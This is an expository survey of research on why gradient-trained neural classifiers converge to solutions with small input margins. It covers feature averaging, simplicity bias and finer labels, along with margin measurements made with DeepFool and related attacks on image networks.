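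The robust network has 784 hidden neurons. Neuron j divides coordinate j by 14 and subtracts 1, which gives 1 on example j and −1 on every other example. Its output weight is +1 or −1, depending on that example's class. If a perturbation is shorter than 14, the example's own neuron stays active and all the others stay inactive, so the predicted class cannot change. Each neuron adds 1 + 1/196 + 1 to the squared norm of the parameters, for a total of 1,572.

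The averaging network has only two hidden neurons, one for each class. Each neuron has a weight of 1/28 on the 392 coordinates that belong to its class and no bias, and the output weights are +1 and −1. Every output margin is again exactly 1, but the squared norm is only 2 × (392/784 + 1) = 3. A perturbation of length 1 can reduce the score of a positive example to zero. It lowers all 392 coordinates of the positive class by 1/28 and raises all 392 coordinates of the negative class by 1/28, which cuts the output of the positive neuron from 1 to 0.5 and raises that of the negative neuron from 0 to 0.5. Any longer step in this direction, −Σ yᵢxᵢ, changes the predicted class.

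The parameter-space margin is 1/3 for the averaging network and 1/1,572 for the robust one. By this measure, the averaging network is 524 times better, even though its input margin is only a fourteenth as large.

The lower bound on the input margin explains how this is possible. The Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is at most Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which is at most ‖θ‖²/2. So if the output margins are 1, the input margin is at least 2/‖θ‖². The table compares this guarantee with the actual minimal margin.

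| Network | Squared norm of θ | Guaranteed l2 input margin | Actual l2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 1,572 | 0.0013 | 14 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 785 | 0.0025 | 1.41 |
| Two averaging neurons | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Two averaging neurons, adjusted to a KKT point | 2.45 | 0.82 | 1 |

Reducing the weights raises the guarantee from almost nothing to nearly the true value, while the true value collapses. Most of the collapse comes from the biases. Vardi and colleagues compare the robust network with one whose neurons point in the same directions but have no biases. Every neuron then sits exactly at its threshold on the other examples, so small increases in many coordinates all affect the score. The biases protect the robust network from this, but they account for half of its squared norm. (Shifting scale between the layers without changing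 the scores would reduce the other networks' norms further, from 785 to 56 and from 3 to 2.83, but it would barely change the 1,572.)

The example only illustrates the theorem, because it has 784 inputs, three times as many as the theorem allows, and the simple averaging network is not a KKT point. The network in the last row is a KKT point. It differs from the averaging network in that each neuron also has a positive bias and puts a third as much weight, with the opposite sign, on the coordinates of the other class. Gradient flow's conditions therefore permit a fragile solution on these data. For smaller data sets, the theorem rules out robust solutions altogether.

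### Larger data sets and wider networks

Vardi and colleagues extended the theorem to data sets of any size, if the examples with an output margin of exactly 1 are few enough and close enough to orthogonal. The remaining examples can lie anywhere, including in clusters. The guarantee covers only the examples with that margin, and nobody can check the condition before training.

Their experiments suggest that the phenomenon persists beyond the size limit in the proof. They drew inputs at random from a sphere of radius √d, with d from 100 to 1,000, and used between d^0.5 and d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 at the upper end). After training networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, they looked for the shortest multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ that flipped the classification of every example whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest. This group included at least 92% of the training examples, and the perturbation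 was much shorter than √d in every case.

When there were as many training examples as input dimensions, the perturbation needed to change the classification was nearly the same for networks with 100 hidden neurons as for networks with 8,000. Extra width did not help gradient training find a robust solution in these experiments, although some theoretical bounds suggest that a network needs many parameters to be robust.

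These trials differed from ordinary training. The labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, to get close to a KKT point. The theorem concerns the limit, so it does not by itself show that a network is fragile when training stops much earlier.

### From single examples to clusters

Robustness on new inputs also matters more than robustness on memorised training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the individual points with k clusters. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and Gaussian noise spreads the examples around them. Every example in a cluster has the same label, and a class can contain several clusters.

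They proved that with high probability over the training data, every KKT point classifies new examples accurately, even if the network has far more parameters than there are training examples. The number of training examples needs to grow only in proportion to k, up to logarithmic factors. But the same KKT points are fragile, because a perturbation much shorter than √d changes the classification of a new example, while another two-layer ReLU network withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, not on the example or the trained network. High test accuracy is therefore no evidence against fragility, which can occur without overfitting or mislabelled data.

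The assumptions of the theorem are demanding, however. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and p is now the largest absolute inner product between two cluster means, it requires

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

With exactly orthogonal means and σ = 1, meeting this requirement takes more than a million dimensions even for two clusters. Smaller noise relaxes the requirement considerably. With σ = 1/√d, the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image allow nine clusters. The theorem shows that accuracy and fragility can have a common cause, but its constants are too large for it to apply directly to noisy data of ordinary size.

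### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, described the fragile solution explicitly and proved that gradient descent reaches it in a finite number of steps. Their data consist of k clusters, divided into two classes of comparable size. The cluster centres μⱼ are exactly orthogonal and have length √d, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. They fixed the output weights of a two-layer network, half positive and half negative, and trained the hidden weights and biases on the logistic loss from small random starting values.

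They call the result feature averaging. With high probability, the weights of every hidden neuron with a positive output weight come close to a multiple of the sum of the positive cluster centres, and the weights of the other neurons come close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The biases stay small. The network behaves like the two-neuron averaging network above, with clusters in place of single examples. It classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) flip nearly all of these classifications. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases withstands perturbations of length √d/3.

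The objection that training never reaches a KKT point does not apply to this result, which holds from roughly 1/η steps onwards, where η is the learning rate, up to a number of steps that grows exponentially in about √k. But the result requires even stronger assumptions about size. The dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷, so data with k = 10 clusters would need around ten billion dimensions if the constants were near 1.

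Averaging also appeared in simulations far outside this range. Li and colleagues used 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples and 100 training steps. Each neuron's weights were almost equally correlated with all five cluster centres of its class. The pattern persisted with 50,000 examples, and also when the centres had somewhat different lengths or were only nearly orthogonal.

At this scale, an averaging network has an input margin of about √(3,072/10), or 17.5, at a cluster centre. The centres are 78.4 apart, so the best possible margin there is 39.2, and averaging loses a little over half of it. A typical example has length 78, so an l2 perturbation of 17.5 is not tiny. With only ten clusters, averaging therefore cannot by itself account for imperceptible perturbations.

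Li and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the scale of the starting weights from 0.00001 to 0.001, and concluded that networks average their features only when both are small. Changing these settings does not change the training objective. But a network that does not average its features exactly may still be fragile, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to KKT points regardless of the starting weights.

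Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image features. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, took a pre-trained ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) and replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons. After they trained this network on the two-group labels, the hidden weights for each group correlated about equally with the average features of each of its five classes. They found the same averaging with features from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Both tests used a small classifier on features that another training run had already separated into clusters, so they support the claim that gradient descent averages such features, but not that deep networks build fragile features from pixels in the same way.

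### Finer labels

If averaging arises because the class labels don't distinguish the clusters, training on cluster labels should prevent it. Li and colleagues proved that it does in their model. They trained a two-layer network with cross-entropy loss to predict each example's cluster, using one output per cluster, and then combined the cluster probabilities to predict the original two classes. Each hidden neuron came to align with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of length up to √d/10, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

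Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness, because some networks fit them perfectly and remain fragile. Li and colleagues constructed one by adding the sum of all the centres in a class to the weights of each cluster neuron in that class. This network has nearly zero loss and perfect accuracy, but perturbations of order √(d/k) still flip its two-class predictions. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias improves robustness with k labels even though it harms robustness with two.

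They then tested whole networks, training ResNet18 from scratch with either two labels or ten. For the two-label networks, they divided the MNIST digits into odd and even, and the CIFAR-10 classes into the same two groups of five. To compare the networks on the same task, they added up the ten-label network's scores within each group. They attacked both networks with projected gradient descent, a standard iterative search for damaging perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the ten-label network stayed more accurate than the two-label network on both data sets, in both the l2 and l-infinity norms.

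In the simulation with ten clusters, finer labels gave slightly better robustness than adversarial training. Adversarial training worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to the ceiling of 39.2. The comparison on real images is less conclusive about the mechanism, because ten labels carry more information than two and could improve a network's features in other ways. Relabelling also changes the training objective.

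### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the activation function instead, which leaves the objective as it was. Their polynomial ReLU raises the neuron's ordinary output to a power p and divides by the norm of its weights to the power p − 1:

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A neuron that points halfway between several clusters therefore responds much more weakly than one that points directly at one cluster.

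Min and Vidal compared two classifiers on K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1 and small noise. An ordinary ReLU network that averages the centres of each class becomes vulnerable to perturbations of radius about 1/√K. A polynomial network with p ≥ 2 and one neuron per centre stays robust up to a radius of about √2/2, or 0.71. No classifier can have a larger margin at every centre, because √2/2 is half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, the two radii are about 0.1 and 0.71.

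The case p = 2 shows why the polynomial network needs no biases. Suppose a perturbation lowers an example's coordinate along its own centre by a, and moves it a total distance b towards the centres of the other class. The score falls from 1 to (1 − a)² − b², however the perturbation divides b among those centres, because the squares of orthogonal components add up to the squared length. The score reaches zero when a + b = 1, and the shortest such perturbation has a = b = 1/2 and length 0.71. With ordinary ReLUs, spreading b evenly over K/2 centres would multiply its effect by √(K/2).

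Min and Vidal wrote down the classifiers in these results but did not prove that training would find them. They conjectured that with small starting weights and enough neurons, gradient flow approaches the averaging classifier for p = 1 and the robust one for p from 3 up to some limit. If p is too large, nearly all the responses and gradients vanish and training stalls. Li and colleagues have since proved the p = 1 part in their setting, where the output weights are fixed. Min and Vidal addressed the polynomial part in a 2025 follow-up, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Gaussian mixture models, the same kind of clustered data). According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), the follow-up proves that gradient flow with polynomial ReLUs finds classifiers whose robust radius does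 not shrink as the number of clusters grows.

This is the clearest theoretical case of a robust solution reached without changing the training objective. Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with their activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real data sets. Their guarantee, however, depends on orthogonal clusters and a single hidden layer.

### How long the robust limit takes

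Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it can take a very long time to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied nearly the smallest possible non-linear case, with one training point in each class, at −1 and +1 on the real line, and two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights. The best decision boundary is at zero, with a margin of 1. Gradient flow on the exponential loss converges to this boundary once the loss falls below 0.5.

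Gradient descent with a constant step size of at most 0.5 converges to the same limit. But for almost all starting weights that satisfy the same loss condition, the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The slow rate of linear classifiers therefore also applies to at least one network with a hidden layer.

The cause is easy to see in the later part of training, when each neuron responds to only one of the two points. The boundary then lies at

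(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never exactly zero. The boundary moves towards the centre only because the denominator grows, which it does as ln t.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a common random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a low loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator's absolute value settled at 1 or more. For the margin in such a trial to come within 0.01 of the best value, the denominator would have to reach about 100, which would take on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

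The margin can stay large even while it approaches its best value slowly. One example starts with w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25, zero biases and a step size of 0.3, which falls within the range that Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse in detail. By direct calculation, the margin starts at 1, because the boundary is already at zero, then drops to about 0.79 after 100 steps and recovers to about 0.91 after a million. Training makes this network less robust at first and then very slowly more robust, but the boundary never comes close to either point.

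Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, because the same dynamics could arise in a small part of them. This is plausible but unproven. Increasing the step size as the loss falls makes linear classifiers converge much faster, but in a ReLU network the larger steps might overshoot and leave neurons permanently inactive.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

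The number of clusters, k, matters most. For orthogonal clusters with centres of length √d, averaging gives a margin of √(d/k) at the centres, and the best possible margin is √(d/2). The ratio of the first to the second is √(2/k). With one cluster in each class the ratio is 1, so averaging does not reduce the margin, but it is 0.45 with ten clusters and 0.05 with 784. The robust limit that Smorodinsky and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the negative theorems, because with a single example in each class there is nothing to average.

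When a class contains many clusters, whether the network settles on a fragile solution depends on whether training leads to separate neurons for separate clusters. With ordinary ReLUs and two labels it does not, because one averaged direction fits all the clusters of a class with less total weight. Polynomial ReLUs make averaged directions inefficient, and with finer labels, averaged directions are not enough to tell the clusters apart.

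Both the negative theorems and the positive results for many clusters assume near-orthogonality, which is the hardest of their assumptions to carry over to images. Raw pixel values are never negative, so two images usually have a large positive inner product. Subtracting the mean image removes much of this overlap but does not make images of similar objects orthogonal. The cluster models allow similar examples within a cluster, but they still require different clusters to point in nearly orthogonal directions.

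## Experiments on constructed data: how a few training points set the boundary

Most of the theorems above concern the minimal margin, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, so one unusual example can change it greatly. With constructed data, researchers know which directions separate the classes and how large the margin could be, so they can test how the positions of the training examples determine the boundary.

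### Why the minimal margin is fragile

Suppose 2,000 positive examples lie evenly spaced between 2 and 10 on a line, and 2,000 negative examples lie evenly spaced between −10 and −2. The best boundary is at 0, with a minimal margin of 2. Adding one positive example at −1 moves the best boundary that classifies everything correctly to −1.5 and reduces the minimal margin to 0.5, because the closest examples of opposite classes are now at −1 and −2. All the other examples could move farther from the boundary without changing either number.

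| Summary of the input margins | Before, boundary at 0 | After, boundary at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5th percentile | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 |

The mean does not change because the shift adds 1.5 to the margin of every original positive example and takes 1.5 from every negative one. The median does not reveal the shift either, and in general nearly half the examples could lie right next to the boundary without affecting it. The 5th percentile does change, but it does not show how small the margins of the worst 200 examples are. The full distribution shows that about 375 examples now have margins below 2, where previously none did. Unless it is split by class, however, it does not show that all but one of these examples are negative, and even then it does not show the direction in which the boundary is close.

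For a fixed classifier, the minimum margin cannot rise as the sample grows, so minimum margins from data sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. The minimum also does not distinguish a classifier with one vulnerable example from one that is equally vulnerable everywhere. In the example above, leaving the boundary at 0 may well be the better choice, because it would misclassify only the new point and keep a margin of at least 2 for the other 4,000.

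Gradient descent on the logistic loss instead moves the boundary to −1.5 in the limit, however many examples there are on the other side. By direct calculation, with 1,000 negative examples at exactly −2, the boundary would eventually be at about −1.5 + 3.7/w, where w is the classifier's weight. The majority's influence disappears slowly as w grows.

### Margins in chosen directions

A single distance to the boundary also does not show which features of the data determine where the boundary lies. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures margins separately in different directions. Its first data set has 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. One coordinate is ε = 5 for positive examples and −ε for negative ones, and the other 99 contain Gaussian noise of variance 1, unrelated to the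 class. A random rotation then mixes all the coordinates, so that the direction that separates the classes does not coincide with any single input.

They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons, which classified all the test data correctly. For each of 1,000 examples, they looked for the shortest perturbation within a chosen subspace that changed the predicted class. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear around the current input and steps towards the estimated boundary. DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation, so its results are upper estimates of the true margins. The table gives the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the margins for the network and for a linear classifier trained by logistic regression on the same kind of data.

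| Allowed directions | Network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction only | 1.74 / 2.50 / 3.22 | 2.39 / 2.49 / 2.60 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 / 12.36 / 31.60 | 36.7 / 38.3 / 39.9 |
| Three random noise directions | 30.7 / 102 / 230 | 185 / 193 / 201 |
| Three random directions | 17.2 / 27.9 / 80.6 | 11.6 / 12.1 / 12.6 |

Judging by the medians in the useful direction, the classes were probably at 2.5 and −2.5, with ε as the distance between them, though the paper does not say so. If the classes were at 5 and −5, a linear classifier could not be about 2.5 from nearly all the examples on both sides, because the two distances would average about 5. If they were at 2.5 and −2.5, the network's median margin is as large as a straight boundary allows.

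The network and the linear classifier have almost the same median in the useful direction, but the network's 5th percentile is much lower. The network is also more sensitive to the noise. Perturbations confined to the noise directions need a median length of 12.4 to change its decision, about a third of the length needed for the linear classifier. The network's median is still longer than the entire noise component of a typical example, which is about 10.

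Even the linear classifier gives the noise some weight, because its training set is finite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a single gradient step from zero weights, using a loss that rewards larger correct scores. With N examples, the useful weight becomes Nε, while each noise weight is a sum of N random terms and has a typical size of √N. As N grows, the noise weights shrink relative to the useful weight, but they do not vanish.

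The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions out of 100 capture on average 3% of the squared length of a linear classifier's weight vector, so the margin within them should be about √(100/3), or 5.8, times the ordinary margin. (The paper mistakenly prints the inverse of this ratio.) Someone who measured only in random directions would find large margins everywhere and could miss the useful direction.

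### A small displacement that changes the feature

A network can separate the classes in the second data set in two ways. Along the first direction, the classes again differ by a small displacement ε. Along the second, positive examples lie at −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and negative examples at −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50. The other 98 directions contain noise. A single straight boundary across the first direction separates the classes with a margin of at most ε. A boundary that alternates along the second direction needs eleven crossings but has a margin of 5 for any ε.

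Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same kind of network on versions of this data set that differed only in ε. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and was almost insensitive to the first direction. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the first direction and its boundary was straight. Moving each example by half a unit, a small distance compared with the typical example's length of about 36, was enough to produce a completely different decision boundary.

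The change also made the network less robust. When the network switches, the straight boundary has a margin of at most 0.5, or 0.25 if ε is again the full distance between the classes, while the alternating boundary would still give a margin of 5. Increasing ε to move the classes farther apart can therefore lead gradient training to a margin at least ten times smaller.

The result did not depend on the random seed. The networks classified all the test data correctly on both sides of the switch, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Adding weight decay of 0.001 prevented the network from learning the task, leaving training accuracy at 50%, so it did not produce the straight boundary at smaller ε.

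Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that put all the examples of a class into one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible. When ε is tiny, such paths are hard to find because they run almost parallel to the second direction. The conjecture is consistent with the switch but does not predict the value of ε at which it occurs, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that other biases could have the same effect. Modas's 2022 thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, reports both experiments again with the same numbers, but it is not an independent replication because Modas co-authored the original paper.

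These experiments moved every training example. To test moving only a few, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 training images at random. They added to each image the perturbation that changed its predicted class, kept its original label and continued training. Test accuracy remained at 90%. The boundary moved much farther away from the 100 altered images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images. This is good evidence that single examples control the boundary near them, but not that 100 examples can reshape it everywhere. Replacing training images with perturbed ones also changes the training objective.

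### The same network under two losses

The loss also affects which training points determine the boundary. Nar and Sastry trained a two-layer network on points in the plane, with several clusters in one class and a single cluster in the other. They compared cross-entropy with squared error using six random seeds, keeping the architecture, data and optimiser the same. The plots for all six seeds show the cross-entropy boundary passing much closer to the data than the squared-error boundary.

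Their explanation is that with cross-entropy the nearest examples eventually determine the boundary, as they do for linear classifiers, whereas squared error keeps pulling every score towards its target, so distant examples still affect the boundary. On the line with 4,001 examples, a linear classifier trained with squared error would leave the boundary close to 0 and misclassify the added point.

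The same loss gave the smaller margin in all six runs, which is unlikely to be luck. If the two losses were equally likely to do worse in each run, the probability of this result would be only 1 in 32. But the runs differ only in their starting weights and all use one data set, so they are no evidence about other arrangements of the clusters. Nar and Sastry also report no margin values, and their pictures show the boundary only after a finite amount of training, so the cross-entropy margin could still have been growing when training stopped.

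The ranking can reverse, so squared error is not inherently the safer loss. Suppose half the examples are negative and lie at −2, and the other half are positive, split equally between 2 and 50. Direct calculation shows that a linear classifier trained with squared error puts its boundary at 12 and misclassifies every example at 2, because the loss penalizes the distant examples for scoring above 1. Cross-entropy leads to a boundary at 0, with the best possible margin. A network with a hidden layer need not fail in this way, because its scores can be nonlinear and fit all three groups.

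Two-dimensional data is also a favourable setting for squared error. Nar and Sastry proved that if gradient descent with a fixed step size converges on this loss, the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network has an upper bound that depends on the biases and the training inputs and gets tighter as the step size increases. The bound is finite only if the examples that activate each hidden neuron span the input space, which takes just two linearly independent examples in the plane.

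Their corresponding bound for cross-entropy requires the support vectors that activate each neuron to be linearly independent. Three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent, so if the data lie in a plane, three support vectors activating one neuron make the bound useless. Images often lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, where both conditions are likely to fail. When Nar and Sastry trained a four-layer network to distinguish horses from planes in CIFAR-10, neither loss gave a large margin on test images.

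### Simplicity bias

In the displacement experiment, the network learned a straight boundary instead of one with a large margin. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of preference directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured the simplicity of a feature by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Their main data set has 50 coordinates, again mixed by a random rotation. The first coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, and separating them takes four linear pieces. Each coordinate alone determines the class, and neighbouring regions are always 0.2 apart.

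A network that uses only the first coordinate has a minimal margin of at most 0.1. Using all 50 makes a minimal margin of 0.71 possible, because any two examples from different classes differ by at least 0.2 in every coordinate and are therefore at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. Averaging 50 suitable one-coordinate classifiers achieves this margin. Averaging is robust here because each example contains all the features, but it is fragile on the cluster data, where each example contains only one.

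To test which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace the values in some coordinates with values drawn from other examples, which breaks their connection to the class. They measure how well the network's scores still rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced this ranking measure to about 0.5. Randomising all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the network's scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden neurons on data with 249 complex coordinates. The networks were able to use the complex coordinates, since they learned them and reached 100% accuracy when the data lacked the simple one.

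The same pattern appeared in composite images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, used only the digit. Randomising the photographs had no effect, even though one of these networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

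A small perturbation of the simple feature should then change many predictions at once, and Shah and colleagues found single perturbations that did this. On the 50-coordinate data, 99.6% of the perturbation was along the simple coordinate, and different architectures were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation. On the composite images, 99.3% of the perturbation was on the digit.

They also proved a version of the result for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. The first input coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones, and the rest are noise. After a bounded number of gradient steps, the weights on the first coordinate are larger than those on the second by a factor of about √d, where d is the input dimension. A likely reason is that the second coordinate is symmetric, so it has no average correlation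 with the label and the first steps from small random weights learn almost nothing from it. By the time the network could start to use it, the first coordinate has already reduced the loss. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the output margin reaches 1, so learning then stops.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so longer training might eventually lead the network to use the other features. The experiments do not settle this, because Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 epochs. An output margin of about 4.6 is enough to give that loss, so their results describe networks after ordinary amounts of training rather than in the limit of infinite training.

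Within that range, the preference was hard to dislodge. On related data with seven bands per complex coordinate, Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers (stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp) with four activation functions. The ranking score after randomising the simple coordinate stayed between 0.495 and 0.505 in every combination. Making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller had no effect either. Adversarial training increased the margin somewhat, but the networks still ignored the complex coordinates. (Their standard runs included a very small penalty on the squared weights, so the objective was not quite the plain loss.)

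Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while each complex coordinate still determined the class perfectly. Fully connected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 94% to 95% on test data. They had apparently memorised the training examples that the simple coordinate could not classify. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

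The displacement experiment shows that a network does not always learn the simplest predictive feature. When ε was below 0.2, the network learned a boundary with eleven crossings instead of using a linear feature that predicted the labels perfectly. This result probably differs from that of Shah and colleagues because of the relative sizes of the gaps. Their simple and complex features have equal gaps, whereas in the displacement data the network used the linear feature only once its gap reached somewhere between a fiftieth and a tenth of the gap in the alternating pattern. A network can therefore favor a simpler feature even when its margin is considerably smaller, but not when it is arbitrarily small.

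### The limits of constructed data

Constructed data can separate causes that occur together in images, but they leave out other properties of images, most obviously high dimension. In two dimensions, a worst-case perturbation changes a linear score only about √2 times as much as a random one of the same size, compared with 28 times for a 784-pixel image. A two-dimensional example therefore cannot reproduce the main reason why tiny changes to many pixels are so effective. The other data sets have 50 or more dimensions, but their designers chose how many of those carry information about the class.

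The experiments also depend on knowing the features in advance. Modas points out that the discriminative features of real data sets are usually unknown, so researchers can establish their role only by manipulating the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, make a related criticism, arguing that the evidence for simplicity bias comes from partly artificial data, such as the composite images, because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Counting linear pieces can measure simplicity when each feature is a separate coordinate, but it is unclear how to count them for a feature such as the shape of a car.

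Every label in these data sets is correct. The uninformative values in the simple coordinate are not label noise, because the remaining coordinates still determine the class. Real data sets contain labelling mistakes, and the minimal margin is very sensitive to them. On the line with 2,000 evenly spaced examples in each class, giving one example in the middle of the positive class a negative label would reduce the largest possible minimal margin from 2 to 0.002, half the distance between that example and its neighbours. A tiny minimal margin on real data may therefore come from a few wrong labels, regardless of the network or training method.

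## Measurements: how close the inputs of trained image classifiers lie to the boundary

Researchers know the largest margin a classifier could have on constructed data, but on images even a trained network's actual margin is hard to measure. The decision boundary is a curved surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and its nearest point could lie in any direction. Researchers therefore find a lower and an upper bound on the input margin.

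A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin. If a perturbation of size 0.05 changes the predicted class, the margin is at most 0.05. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. Verifiers are programs that give lower bounds by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the class. The Lipschitz bound is a simple example, but on the small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, it left a gap of a factor of about eighty between the lower and upper bounds. Stronger attacks and more exact verifiers narrow this gap.

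### Searching for the shortest perturbation

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, is the attack that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used to measure margins in chosen directions. It applies the exact formula for a linear classifier over and over:

1. For each rival class, compute the gap g between the correct class's score and the rival's score at the current point, and the gradient of g.
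2. Treat each gap as linear, so that the estimated distance to a tie is g/‖∇g‖.
3. Pick the rival with the smallest estimated distance, and move that far in the direction in which its gap shrinks fastest.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise return to step 1 from the new point.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepFool usually takes about three rounds. They also note that it stops as soon as the class changes, so the perturbation it returns is not guaranteed to be the shortest.

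DeepFool can overstate the margin, as a small example shows. Suppose the sign of the score F(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂² decides between two classes, and the input is (0, 0.5). The score is 1.75 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1.75/√2, or 1.24. A step of that length against the gradient leads to (0.875, 1.375), where the score is −0.77. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops after one round with a perturbation of length 1.24. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.31, 1.30), 0.86 from the input, so DeepFool overstates the margin by 44%. This happens partly because the step overshoots the boundary and partly because the gradient at the input does not line up with the direction to the nearest boundary point.

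### An estimate with an error bound

Brau and colleagues remove the overshoot. Their method keeps the gradient direction at the input but searches along it for the first point where the score reaches zero. In the example, this happens at a distance t of 0.93. The direction may still be wrong, so t is only an upper bound on the true distance d. Their theorem limits the error for inputs that lie within some radius σ of the boundary:

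t/ρ < d ≤ t.

Here ρ is a number between √2 and 2, and σ depends on ρ. The proof uses the fact that, close to a smooth boundary, the gradient at the input is nearly parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary is nearly flat. A straight line along the gradient must then cross the boundary before it has gone much farther than d.

How close the input must be for the guarantee to hold depends on the curvature of the score. Brau and colleagues derive a guaranteed radius proportional to the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative. The radius is greatest at ρ ≈ 1.46, where the constant of proportionality is about 0.13. In the example the ratio is 1/2, so the guarantee covers only inputs within about 0.07 of the boundary. The true distance of 0.86 does lie between t/1.46 = 0.64 and t = 0.93, but the theorem does not guarantee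 this for an input so far from the boundary.

This ratio is hard to compute for a real network, and a ReLU network does not have the smooth derivatives that the proof assumes, so Brau and colleagues estimated σ from data. The bound is provable only when σ is known, so in practice it is an estimate. They compared t with the distance found by a much slower search, which minimises the length of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the class unchanged and tries many weights for the penalty. At ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimated radius was between a fifth and a half of the mean distance to the boundary, depending on the data set, so it covers only inputs unusually close to the boundary. In a test with four attacks, the bound failed for at least one image within the estimated radius, which had an adversarial example closer than t/ρ.

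The same experiments show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives mean l2 distances on test images for four networks with ordinary training. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing along the gradient | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
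| DeepFool | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Slow penalty search | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.62 |

All twelve numbers are upper estimates, including those in the last row, which Brau and colleagues treat as the ground truth. DeepFool's estimates exceed those of the slow search by 20% to 47%. The columns cannot be compared with each other because at least three of the networks take standardised pixel values instead of values between 0 and 1.

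Brau and colleagues also don't require a perturbed image to have valid pixel values. The nearest point across the boundary may therefore not be a valid image, so the nearest adversarial image is at least as far away as that point.

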